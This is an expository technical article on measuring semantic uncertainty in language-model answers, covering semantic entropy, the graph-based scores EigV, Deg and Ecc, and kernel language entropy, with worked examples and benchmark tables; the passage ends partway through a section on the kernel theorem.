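# Measures of semantic uncertainty beyond clustering by bidirectional entailment

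## How does clustering by bidirectional entailment measure uncertainty, and what does it leave out?

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token partly at random from a probability distribution. Its answers may therefore differ when it is asked the same question several times. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to turn signals such as this variation into a number that is high when an answer is likely to be wrong, so that a system can withhold the answer or pass the question to a person.

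The best-known measure of this kind is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) revised the formula and tested it on newer models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They use it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model sometimes names the target of the cancer drug sotorasib as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. Resampling will not expose a popular misconception that a model has learned and repeats every time.

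### Why meaning and not wording

The standard measure of spread is entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, which is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. When applied to a language model's exact word sequences, entropy combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although 90% of the probability is now on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33, which is the figure someone deciding whether to trust the model would want.

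Computing this sum over every sentence a model might write is infeasible because the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with length, so in practice the method uses a few sampled answers.

### Semantic entropy step by step

Farquhar and colleagues first sample ten answers from the model at temperature 1, where temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. They sample one more at temperature 0.1 to represent the model's best answer, and they mark that answer right or wrong. How much these settings matter is not quite settled. Farquhar and colleagues saw little sensitivity to them, while Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5 and found that at 1.5 many answers became nonsense, which no later step can sort by meaning.

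An entailment model (also called an NLI model, for natural language inference) then compares the meanings of the answers. This classifier takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, which is far smaller than the models they tested. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a claim and so entails nothing. Two answers count as having the same meaning if each entails the other. Both directions are necessary because "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not vice versa.

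A greedy algorithm then builds the semantic clusters:

1. The first answer opens a cluster.
2. The algorithm compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, in both directions.
3. If the two entail each other, the new answer joins that cluster. If it matches none, it opens its own.

Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, and usually far fewer, because most answers fall into a few clusters. With a 30-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Kuhn and colleagues counted 1.89 clusters on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. They also checked the equivalence judgements by labelling 300 examples by hand, and found that 92.7% were correct.

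What remains is the entropy. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, and the probability of a cluster, $p(C_i \mid x)$ for a question $x$, is the sum over its members. Long answers have tiny products, so Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead, a correction that they say has some empirical success and little theory behind it. After that correction the cluster values can add up to more than one, so they divide by the total:

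$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x), \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{p(C_i \mid x)}{\sum_j p(C_j \mid x)}$$

The 2023 paper averaged the log-probabilities of the clusters without this division. Later work generally uses the normalised version, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) do in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

### How to tell whether an uncertainty score works

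Uncertainty has no true value to check against, so researchers test a score by how well it predicts errors. They label each answer right or wrong, and the score should be high for the wrong ones. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers on the subject and found that 146 test against correctness.

The usual metric for evaluating an uncertainty measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, a model might get two questions wrong, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four wrong–right pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends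 only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a hundred would not change it.

Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 on this measure for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over word sequences, across 30 combinations of model and dataset.

AUARC, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, is closer to how someone would use the score. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed such curves for classifiers that may decline to answer. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, applied the area under them to language models. The idea is to reject the most uncertain answers one after another and average the accuracy of what is left. With the same four questions:

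| Answers kept | Scores kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

The average is 0.67. Random rejection would average 0.50, the model's accuracy without rejection, and an oracle that rejected both wrong answers first would reach 0.79.

Those two bounds matter when reading published figures, because AUARC rises with the accuracy of the model under test. In the TriviaQA results of Lin and colleagues, semantic entropy scores 79.2% with LLaMA and only 51.1% with the weaker model OPT. But the random and oracle scores are 61.2% and 87.0% for LLaMA, and 25.8% and 54.7% for OPT. Semantic entropy therefore achieves about 70% of the possible gain over random with LLaMA and 88% with OPT, so it performs better with OPT despite the lower score.

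### A comparison model and a summary formula

Semantic entropy is one of many measures that follow a recipe Lin and colleagues described in 2023: sampling answers, computing a similarity for every pair, and turning the similarities into a score. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write this as $U = F(S)$, where $S$ is a similarity matrix with one row and one column per sampled answer. A comparison model (their "operator") fills in the matrix, and a summary formula $F$ (their "aggregator") reduces it to one number, $U$.

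In semantic entropy, the comparison model is an entailment model that fills the table $S$ with ones and zeros. The summary formula then groups the answers and computes the entropy over the groups. This description doesn't quite fit the original version, which also needs token probabilities that $S$ doesn't contain.

A small example makes the differences between measures easier to see. The question, borrowed from Lin and colleagues, is which city Zeus was the patron god of. Let the model return three answers: A is "Olympia", B is "It was Olympia" and C is "Greece". A and B are equivalent. C is, as Lin and colleagues remark of this pair, neither the same as "Olympia" nor completely different from it. Set its similarity to the other two at 0.5, purely for illustration:

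| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the three answers have equal weight and the clustering step splits C off, the clusters hold 2/3 and 1/3 of the weight, and the entropy is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.64$ nats. If it merges C with the others, there is one cluster and the entropy is 0. Three unrelated answers would give 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers. The measured uncertainty of the same three answers is therefore either more than half the maximum or zero, depending on a single threshold.

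This problem also arises in practice, because researchers have used at least three merging rules under much the same name. Strict bidirectional entailment keeps C separate, because "Greece" does not entail "Olympia". For their experiments on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that merged two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. That rule would merge C if the entailment model classifies "Olympia" as entailing "Greece". Lin and colleagues merged answers whenever entailment was more probable than contradiction in both directions, regardless of the probability of "neither". Under that rule, C could be merged or kept separate.

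### Four losses

Most alternatives to semantic entropy try to fix one or more of four weaknesses that Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

The most visible limitation is the yes-or-no cut between same and different meanings. With a threshold at 0.5, moving C's similarity from 0.49 to 0.51 drops the entropy from 0.64 to 0, while moving it from 0.51 to 0.99 has no effect. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, object that clustering separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as it separates "apple" from "house". Farquhar and colleagues report a failure of this kind in their own results. In the samples they show, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The algorithm put the year and the full date in different clusters and so flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

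Clustering also assumes that sameness of meaning is transitive, so that if P means the same as Q, and Q the same as R, then P means the same as R. Entailment models' outputs are not guaranteed to be transitive, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters might depend on the order of comparison. Suppose the model classifies P and Q as equivalent, and Q and R as equivalent, but not P and R, and each new answer is compared with the first member of each cluster. If the answers are processed in the order P, Q, R, then Q joins P's cluster, but R does not match P and starts its own. With equal weights, the entropy is 0.64. If the order is Q, P, R, both later answers match Q, so there is only one cluster and the entropy is 0.

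A variant in *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) removes the dependence on order by treating any chain of matches as one cluster, so a single mistaken link can merge two large groups. Kuhn and colleagues saw no noticeable problem when they inspected their clusters, but in *Anchor and Check* (2026), which used a small entailment model, 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong.

Semantic entropy also gives one number for the question and none for the individual answers. Lin and colleagues distinguish an uncertainty score, which describes the whole spread of possible answers, from a confidence score, which describes one of them. For a bell curve, the variance is analogous to the uncertainty score, and a particular draw's distance from the mean is analogous to the confidence score. In the Zeus example, B supports A and nothing fully supports C, yet a user shown "Greece" gets the same 0.64 as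 a user shown "Olympia".

Finally, the original formula is a white-box measure because it needs token probabilities as well as the text that the model returns. These probabilities affect the result. If the length-corrected values for A, B and C were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the two clusters would total 1.1 and 0.3, or 0.79 and 0.21 after normalisation, and the entropy would be 0.52 instead of 0.64. But many commercial providers do not supply token probabilities. Lin and colleagues had to leave the semantic-entropy entries for GPT-3.5 blank. For GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues instead used discrete semantic entropy, which replaces each cluster's probability with its share of the samples. The Zeus example weights its samples equally, so its 0.64 is a discrete semantic entropy.

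## How can uncertainty be read from a graph of answer similarities?

Discrete semantic entropy works without token probabilities but still needs clusters, so it treats any two answers as either the same or different in meaning. In 2023, Lin and colleagues proposed three scores that don't use clusters, called EigV, Deg and Ecc. These scores measure uncertainty from a graph in which the sampled answers are points and the strength of each link is the similarity between two answers. They need only the text of the answers.

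### From answers to a graph

A graph, in the mathematical sense, is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each sampled answer is a node, and the edge between two answers has a weight from 0 to 1 that expresses how similar they are. For their main results, Lin and colleagues take the weights from an entailment model, the same DeBERTa-large that Kuhn and colleagues used for clustering. Entailment has a direction, so they average the two directions:

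$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + a_{ji}}{2}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the probability that answer $i$ entails answer $j$. If the model assigns probability 1 to "Olympia" entailing "Greece" and 0 to the reverse, the weight is 0.5, the value assumed in the Zeus example. Two answers that each entail the other with probability 0.5 would get the same weight, so averaging loses the direction of entailment. Liang and colleagues describe a later measure by Da and colleagues, the Directional Entailment Graph, which keeps the direction by using directed edges.

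The degree of a node is the sum of its weights, $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, including a weight of 1 for each answer's similarity to itself. In the Zeus example, A ("Olympia") and B ("It was Olympia") each have degree 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, and C ("Greece") has degree 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. The more similar an answer is to the others, the higher its degree.

### What the eigenvalues count

The next step uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that is a standard tool for finding groups in a graph. Lin and colleagues rely on von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) for this step. The simplest version of the matrix is $D - W$, where $W$ is the table of weights and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

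To see what this matrix does, assign a number $f_i$ to every answer and multiply out:

$$f^\top (D - W) f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2$$

The result is a penalty for giving different numbers to similar answers. It is zero only when every pair of linked answers has the same number.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales when multiplying it, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A symmetric matrix with $m$ rows has $m$ eigenvalues, counting repeats. If the squares of an eigenvector's entries add up to 1, its eigenvalue equals the penalty above, so a zero eigenvalue corresponds to a numbering of the answers with zero penalty. In a connected graph, a numbering has zero penalty only if it gives every answer the same number. If the graph consists of two connected pieces with no edge between them, each piece can have its own number, so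 there are two independent numberings with zero penalty and two zero eigenvalues.

EigV is based on the theorem that the number of zero eigenvalues of the Laplacian equals the number of connected components. A connected component is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along edges and have no edges to nodes outside the set.

Lin and colleagues use a normalised Laplacian, for which the theorem also holds:

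$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, W D^{-1/2}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula divides each weight $w_{ij}$ by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ to correct for some answers having much higher degrees than others. von Luxburg recommends normalised versions in general, partly because clusters from the plain $D - W$ may not converge to anything useful as the number of data points grows.

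If all weights were 0 or 1 and sameness of meaning were transitive, the connected components would be the semantic clusters, and the number of zero eigenvalues would equal the number of clusters, NumSet. With graded weights, almost every pair of answers has some similarity, so the graph is usually connected and has only one zero eigenvalue. But when the links between groups are weak, the other eigenvalues that would have been zero are only slightly above it. Von Luxburg illustrates this with points drawn from four bell curves. When the curves are well apart, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. As the curves overlap more, the gap shrinks and then disappears, at which point a person looking at the data could not tell how many groups there are either.

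### EigV, a cluster count that can be a fraction

EigV adds up how far each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ falls short of 1:

$$\mathrm{EigV} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

An eigenvalue of 0 adds 1 to the count, and an eigenvalue of 0.7 adds 0.3. Eigenvalues of 1 or more add nothing, because only the smallest ones carry much information about clusters. The count is 1 if all the answers are identical and $m$ if no two have anything in common. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as spectral clustering without the last step, which assigns each point to a cluster.

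In the Zeus example, the eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.7 and 1, so EigV is 1 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.3. If C had no similarity to the other two answers, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0 and 1, and EigV would be 2.

These figures can be checked by hand. The values $1 - \lambda_k$ always add up to the sum of $1/d_i$, so when no eigenvalue is above 1, EigV equals that sum, which here is 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.3. The sum also helps explain why the formula counts clusters. In a group of five identical answers with no outside links, each answer has degree 5 and contributes 1/5, so the group contributes 1.

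EigV avoids two of the problems with clustering. When C's similarity to the others rises from 0.49 to 0.51, EigV falls from 1.31 to 1.29, without the sudden drop that a clustering threshold causes. EigV also doesn't depend on the order of comparison. In the example of P, Q and R, where only the match between P and R was missing, it is 1.5 whichever answer comes first.

Lin and colleagues give two real examples, each with ten answers. For a question about which band Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters belonged to (Pink Floyd), the answers had between two and three meanings, and EigV was slightly above 2. For a question about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death (cancer), the answers were more diverse, and EigV was almost 6.

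EigV values shouldn't be read as literal counts of meanings, though. Suppose that 20 answers all differ in meaning, but the comparison model still gives each pair a similarity of 0.1. Every answer then has degree 2.9, and EigV is 20/2.9, or 6.9. McCabe and colleagues point out that EigV can be lower than the number of clusters already observed, although an estimate of the total number of meanings never should be. AUROC and AUARC depend only on how a score orders the questions, so EigV can be too low for every question without affecting them. But an EigV of 3 from one comparison model may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

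EigV also reflects little of how evenly the answers are split. Ten answers in two fully separate groups have an EigV of 2 whether the split is nine to one or five to five, while discrete semantic entropy is 0.33 for the uneven split and 0.69 for the even one. For some purposes, though, the number of meanings is the right quantity. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses EigV to detect ambiguous questions by pooling the answers to a question with the answers to altered versions of it. A high EigV then means the pooled answers separate into several readings.

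### Deg and Ecc

Deg uses the degrees directly and needs no eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{Deg} = \frac{\mathrm{trace}(mI - D)}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(1 - w_{ij})$$

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. If the distance between two answers is 1 minus their similarity, Deg is the average distance over all pairs, including each answer paired with itself. The degrees in the Zeus example sum to 7, so Deg is (9 − 7)/9 = 0.22. If C had no similarity to the other answers, the degrees would sum to 5 and Deg would double to 0.44.

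When the answers form clean clusters, Deg equals the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, differ in meaning. It is 0.18 for the nine-to-one split and 0.50 for the even one, so its response to uneven splits is closer to entropy's than EigV's is. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies average pairwise entailment to answers of at least 100 words. It checks each sentence of one answer against the whole of another, because comparing long texts whole makes nearly every pair look similar.

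Ecc, short for eccentricity, measures how widely the answers scatter in space. Similarities alone give no positions, but the Laplacian's eigenvectors can supply them. Each eigenvector contains one number per answer, and Lin and colleagues use those numbers as coordinates. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues give similar numbers to similar answers, so answers that agree end up close together. If $v_j$ is the position of answer $j$ and $\bar{v}$ is the average position, then

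$$\mathrm{Ecc} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert v_j - \bar{v} \rVert^2}$$

Some later papers use a slightly different formula. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the lengths.

Computing Ecc requires choosing how many eigenvectors to use. Lin and colleagues keep those whose eigenvalue is below a cutoff, which they choose from six values between 0.4 and 0.9. This brings back the kind of threshold that the graph was supposed to avoid. In the Zeus example, the second eigenvalue is 0.7, so a cutoff of 0.6 keeps only the first eigenvector. It puts A and B at 0.60 and C at 0.53, and Ecc is 0.05. A cutoff of 0.8 adds the second eigenvector, which puts A and B at −0.38 and C at 0.85, and Ecc rises to 1.

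The jump is a general feature of the formula. When the eigenvectors have length 1, the first adds almost nothing to the sum under the root and each further one adds about 1, so Ecc is close to $\sqrt{k-1}$ if $k$ eigenvectors pass the cutoff. As a score for a whole question, Ecc is therefore nearly a count of the small eigenvalues, much like the cluster count it was meant to refine.

The remaining 0.05 comes from the choice of Laplacian. In this version the first eigenvector is proportional to the square roots of the degrees, so A and C get different coordinates even though they are in the same component. Von Luxburg prefers another normalised version without this side effect. It has the same eigenvalues, so switching to it would change Ecc but not EigV.

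| Similarity of C to A and B | Eigenvalues of $L$ | EigV | Deg | Ecc, cutoff 0.6 | Ecc, cutoff 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.7, 1 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deg falls linearly as C becomes more similar to the other answers. EigV falls faster at first, and a similarity of 0.5 removes 70% of the extra cluster from its count. Deg and Ecc also have versions that score a single answer, Deg by the answer's degree and Ecc by its distance from the centre.

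### How the scores did in 2023

Lin and colleagues tested the scores on OPT and LLaMA (both with 13 billion parameters), LLaMA2, and GPT-3.5, all of which are now several generations old. The questions came from three datasets. TriviaQA (9,960 questions) and Natural Questions (3,610) test recall, while CoQA (7,983) asks about a passage supplied to the model. Each model gave 20 answers per question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to grade the answers against reference answers, and its grades matched their own on about 95% of the answers they checked by hand.

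The figures below are AUARC in percent. Each score describes a question rather than a single answer, so the accuracy it has to predict is the share of that question's 20 answers that are correct.

| Dataset and model | Random | NumSet | SE | EigV | Ecc | Deg | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA | 61.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 85.3 | 87.0 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2 | 76.2 | 91.4 | 94.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
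| TriviaQA, OPT | 25.8 | 39.5 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| CoQA, LLaMA | 62.5 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 81.5 | 86.3 |
| CoQA, LLaMA2 | 78.7 | 83.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 96.9 |
| CoQA, OPT | 53.8 | 60.4 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 | 79.4 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA | 23.6 | 28.2 | 36.0 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 47.7 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2 | 44.1 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 63.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
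| Natural Questions, OPT | 8.6 | 10.4 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 18.4 | 23.3 |

The table omits GPT-3.5, which has no semantic-entropy scores. There, too, all three graph scores beat NumSet on every dataset.

The most striking case is LLaMA on TriviaQA, where Deg achieves 93% of the possible gain over random rejection and semantic entropy achieves 70%, even though semantic entropy also uses token probabilities. Semantic entropy beats all three graph scores in only one row, LLaMA2 on TriviaQA. The graph scores are never more than 1.2 points apart, and Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the choice of graph score.

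Comparing EigV with NumSet is probably the most informative, because EigV is the graded version of NumSet and both use the same answers and entailment model. EigV scores higher in every case, by between 1.7 points (LLaMA2 on TriviaQA) and 13.7 points (LLaMA on CoQA). This is good evidence that discarding the degrees of similarity worsens performance, at least for a plain cluster count.

The test may have put NumSet at a disadvantage, though. NumSet used Lin and colleagues' lenient merging rule, and a stricter one might have done better. Lin and colleagues also tuned the graph scores, setting aside 1,000 questions from each dataset to choose Ecc's cutoff and a temperature for the entailment model. The temperature makes the model's probabilities more or less extreme. It could not improve NumSet, because NumSet's rule depends only on whether entailment is more probable than contradiction, and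 changing the temperature never reverses that order.

### Fewer samples

Twenty answers is twice the usual number, and the graph scores' lead over semantic entropy shrinks with fewer. With three answers from LLaMA on TriviaQA, EigV scores 79.8, Ecc 79.5 and Deg 79.9, against 77.5 for semantic entropy. Going from twenty answers to three lowers the graph scores by more than five points and semantic entropy by less than two. Even three answers are useful, though, since all four measures still score far above the 61.1 of random rejection.

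In most of the other settings, that is enough to reverse the order:

| Answers per question | Settings (of nine) where SE beats all three graph scores |
|---|---|
| 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 |

A likely explanation is that three answers form only three pairs, compared with 190 for twenty answers, so the graph contains very little information, while the token probabilities still provide some information about each answer.

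Sampling temperature matters for a similar reason. LLaMA2 ran with its default settings, a temperature of 0.6 and sampling only from the more probable tokens, whereas the other models ran at temperature 1 without that restriction. This may be why semantic entropy's only win at 20 answers was with LLaMA2. When Lin and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.5, semantic entropy was generally better with few samples, and the graph scores improved from about ten samples on.

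Generating the extra answers also takes most of the time. On the researchers' machine, generating 20 answers with OPT or LLaMA took between 2 and 11 seconds per question. Comparing them took at most about 0.8 seconds, for 380 runs of the entailment model, one for each direction of each pair.

Two measures with similar averages can also disagree about individual questions. Chen and colleagues ran semantic entropy and EigV on QASC, a set of school science questions, with the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. They listed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty under each measure, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.134, so the two lists had fewer than a quarter of their questions in common.

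All three graph scores soon became standard baselines. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) included them in a software library of uncertainty measures. However, white-box methods usually did better in its first benchmark, which also covered translation and summarisation.

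## How does kernel language entropy use degrees of similarity?

Kernel language entropy (KLE), which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a graded version of semantic entropy, just as EigV is a graded version of the cluster count. KLE starts from a similar graph of sampled answers, turns the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues form a probability distribution, and takes the entropy of that distribution. The score therefore depends on how evenly the answers split as well as on how many groups they form. Its main version needs only the text of the answers.

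### Eigenvalues as probabilities

Entropy is calculated from probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1. Semantic entropy takes these probabilities from clusters, while KLE takes them from a matrix $K$ that has one row and one column per answer and meets two conditions.

The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j K_{ij} \ge 0$$

for every choice of numbers $a_i$. For a symmetric matrix, this is the same as having no negative eigenvalues. The matrix must also have unit trace, so its diagonal adds up to 1. The eigenvalues of any matrix add up to its trace, so together the two conditions guarantee eigenvalues that can serve as probabilities. A table of similarities that is positive semidefinite is known as a kernel, which is where the method gets its name.

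The von Neumann entropy of such a matrix is

$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues and $0 \ln 0$ counts as 0. The two forms agree because the logarithm of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and takes the logarithm of each eigenvalue. $K \ln K$ then has the eigenvalues $\lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$, and the trace adds them up. The von Neumann entropy is thus the ordinary (Shannon) entropy of the eigenvalues.

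The von Neumann entropy comes from quantum mechanics, where matrices of this kind describe a system that may be in any of several states. By analogy, Nikitin and colleagues describe each answer as a mixture of pure meanings. Machine-learning researchers also use the von Neumann entropy to measure how diverse a set of items is (Wu and Farnia, 2026, *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle*).

A raw similarity matrix isn't always a valid kernel. In the earlier example of P, Q and R, where only P and R fail to match, the matrix of ones and zeros has eigenvalues of 2.41, 1 and −0.41, and the negative one can't be used as a probability. KLE therefore needs a step that turns any similarity matrix into a valid kernel.

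### Letting heat spread through the graph

Nikitin and colleagues first build a graph with an entailment model, again DeBERTa-large. For each ordered pair of answers, they keep only the model's most probable label and score entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. The edge weight is the sum of the scores in the two directions, so it ranges from 0 for two answers that contradict each other to 2 for two that entail each other. If one answer entails the other and the reverse is neutral, the weight is 1.5.

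The graph Laplacian $L = D - W$ then gives the heat kernel:

$$K_t = e^{-tL}$$

The heat kernel is named after the equation for heat flow. Suppose one unit of heat starts at answer $i$ and flows along the edges, faster where the weights are higher. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the amount of heat at answer $j$ after a time $t$. Heat can also flow through intermediate answers, so P and R end up partly similar because both are linked to Q.

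An eigenvalue $\mu$ of the Laplacian becomes $e^{-t\mu}$ in the heat kernel. Exponentials are always positive, so the kernel is positive semidefinite whether or not the entailment model's verdicts are consistent. The last step is to give it unit trace. With $n$ answers, each entry becomes

$$\frac{K_{ij}}{n\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}$$

which makes every diagonal entry $1/n$.

Nikitin and colleagues also tried the Matérn kernel, $(2\nu/\kappa^2\, I + L)^{-\nu}$. Like the heat kernel, it shrinks the larger eigenvalues of the Laplacian $L$, but by a power rather than an exponential. It has two parameters, $\nu$ and $\kappa$, and its rescaled eigenvalues approach those of the heat kernel as $\nu$ grows.

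In Hoche and colleagues' terms, kernel language entropy is a new summary formula. Its similarities can come from any comparison model, including one trained for the purpose.

### The three answers again

In the Zeus example, A ("Olympia") and B ("It was Olympia") have a similarity of 1, and C ("Greece") has a similarity of 0.5 to both. These weights are half of KLE's sums. Only the product of $t$ and $L$ matters, so halving the weights has the same effect as halving $t$.

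The plain Laplacian of this graph has eigenvalues of 0, 1.5 and 2.5. At $t = 1$ the heat kernel's eigenvalues are 1, 0.22 and 0.08. Of a unit of heat that starts at A, 0.41 is still there, 0.33 has reached B and 0.26 has reached C. After normalisation, the kernel is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

Its eigenvalues are 0.77, 0.16 and 0.07, and their entropy is 0.68 nats. If C has no similarity to the others, the eigenvalues are 0.59, 0.33 and 0.08 and the entropy rises to 0.88. The score moves smoothly between these values, as EigV does.

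A similarity of 0.5 means that the entailment model labels both directions neutral. If it labels "Olympia" as entailing "Greece" and the reverse as neutral, the similarity on this scale is 0.75 and KLE falls to 0.51.

### What the diffusion time does

The time $t$ controls how readily answers merge. At $t = 0$ no heat has moved, so every answer counts as separate and the entropy is at its maximum, $\ln n$. As $t$ grows, heat spreads evenly over each connected part of the graph, and the differences between answers in that part disappear. If the whole graph is connected, the entropy approaches zero.

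| Similarity of C to A and B | KLE, $t = 0.6$ | KLE, $t = 1$ | KLE, $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

At $t = 3$, a half-similar answer counts as almost the same, so most of the distinction between degrees of similarity is lost. At $t = 0.6$, the distinction remains, but even three equivalent answers have an entropy of 0.73.

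Nikitin and colleagues choose $t$ without labelled questions, using what they call entropy convergence plots. They start with a graph that has a fixed number of nodes and no edges, add edges one at a time, and plot the von Neumann entropy after each addition. If $t$ is too large, the entropy drops to nearly zero after a few edges, so sparse and dense graphs would get nearly the same score. They avoid such values and use a default of 0.3, which is 0.6 on the table's halved scale.

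With the usual ten answers, the default behaves better than the three-answer example suggests, because heat can spread along more paths. Ten answers that all entail one another score 0.15 nats, out of a maximum of 2.30. Ten that all contradict one another score 2.30, and ten with a neutral verdict on every pair score 1.30. Strict bidirectional entailment produces ten clusters in both of the last two cases. KLE instead treats neutral pairs as a weaker sign of uncertainty than contradictory ones. This is reasonable when the answers in a neutral pair differ only in detail, but less so when they are competing answers that the entailment model failed to recognise as contradictory.

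The effect of the default $t$ also depends on the scale of the weights. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) keeps $t = 0.3$ but builds the graph from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The same $t$ merges answers more readily if those similarities are generally higher than the entailment scores, and less readily if they are lower. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.kernel_language_entropy* also uses 0.3, and by default divides the entropy by $\ln n$, so its published scores are not in nats.

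### Kernels over clusters, and kernels with token probabilities

A variant called KLE-c clusters the answers first and then builds the graph with one node per cluster. The weight between two clusters is the sum of the scores over all pairs with one answer in each. The matrix is smaller and easier to inspect, and clusters with related meanings can still count as partly similar. But any mistake in the clustering carries over to KLE-c. The smaller matrix also saves little time, since the matrix calculations take negligible time compared with running the language model and the entailment model.

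Another variant adds token probabilities. A weighted average of two kernels is again a kernel, so Nikitin and colleagues define

$$K_{\mathrm{FULL}} = \alpha K_{\mathrm{HEAT}} + (1-\alpha) K_{\mathrm{SE}}$$

where $K_{\mathrm{SE}}$ holds the cluster probabilities from semantic entropy and $\alpha$ is 0.5 by default. This version is a white-box measure. The same device could combine several entailment models.

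### The theorem, and how little it promises

Nikitin and colleagues prove by construction that for any semantic clustering there is a kernel whose von Neumann entropy equals the semantic entropy. If cluster $i$ has $m_i$ answers and probability $p_i$, every entry whose row and column both belong to cluster $i$ is $p_i/m_i$. Entries between different clusters are zero, so sorting the answers by cluster gives a matrix with square blocks along the diagonal.

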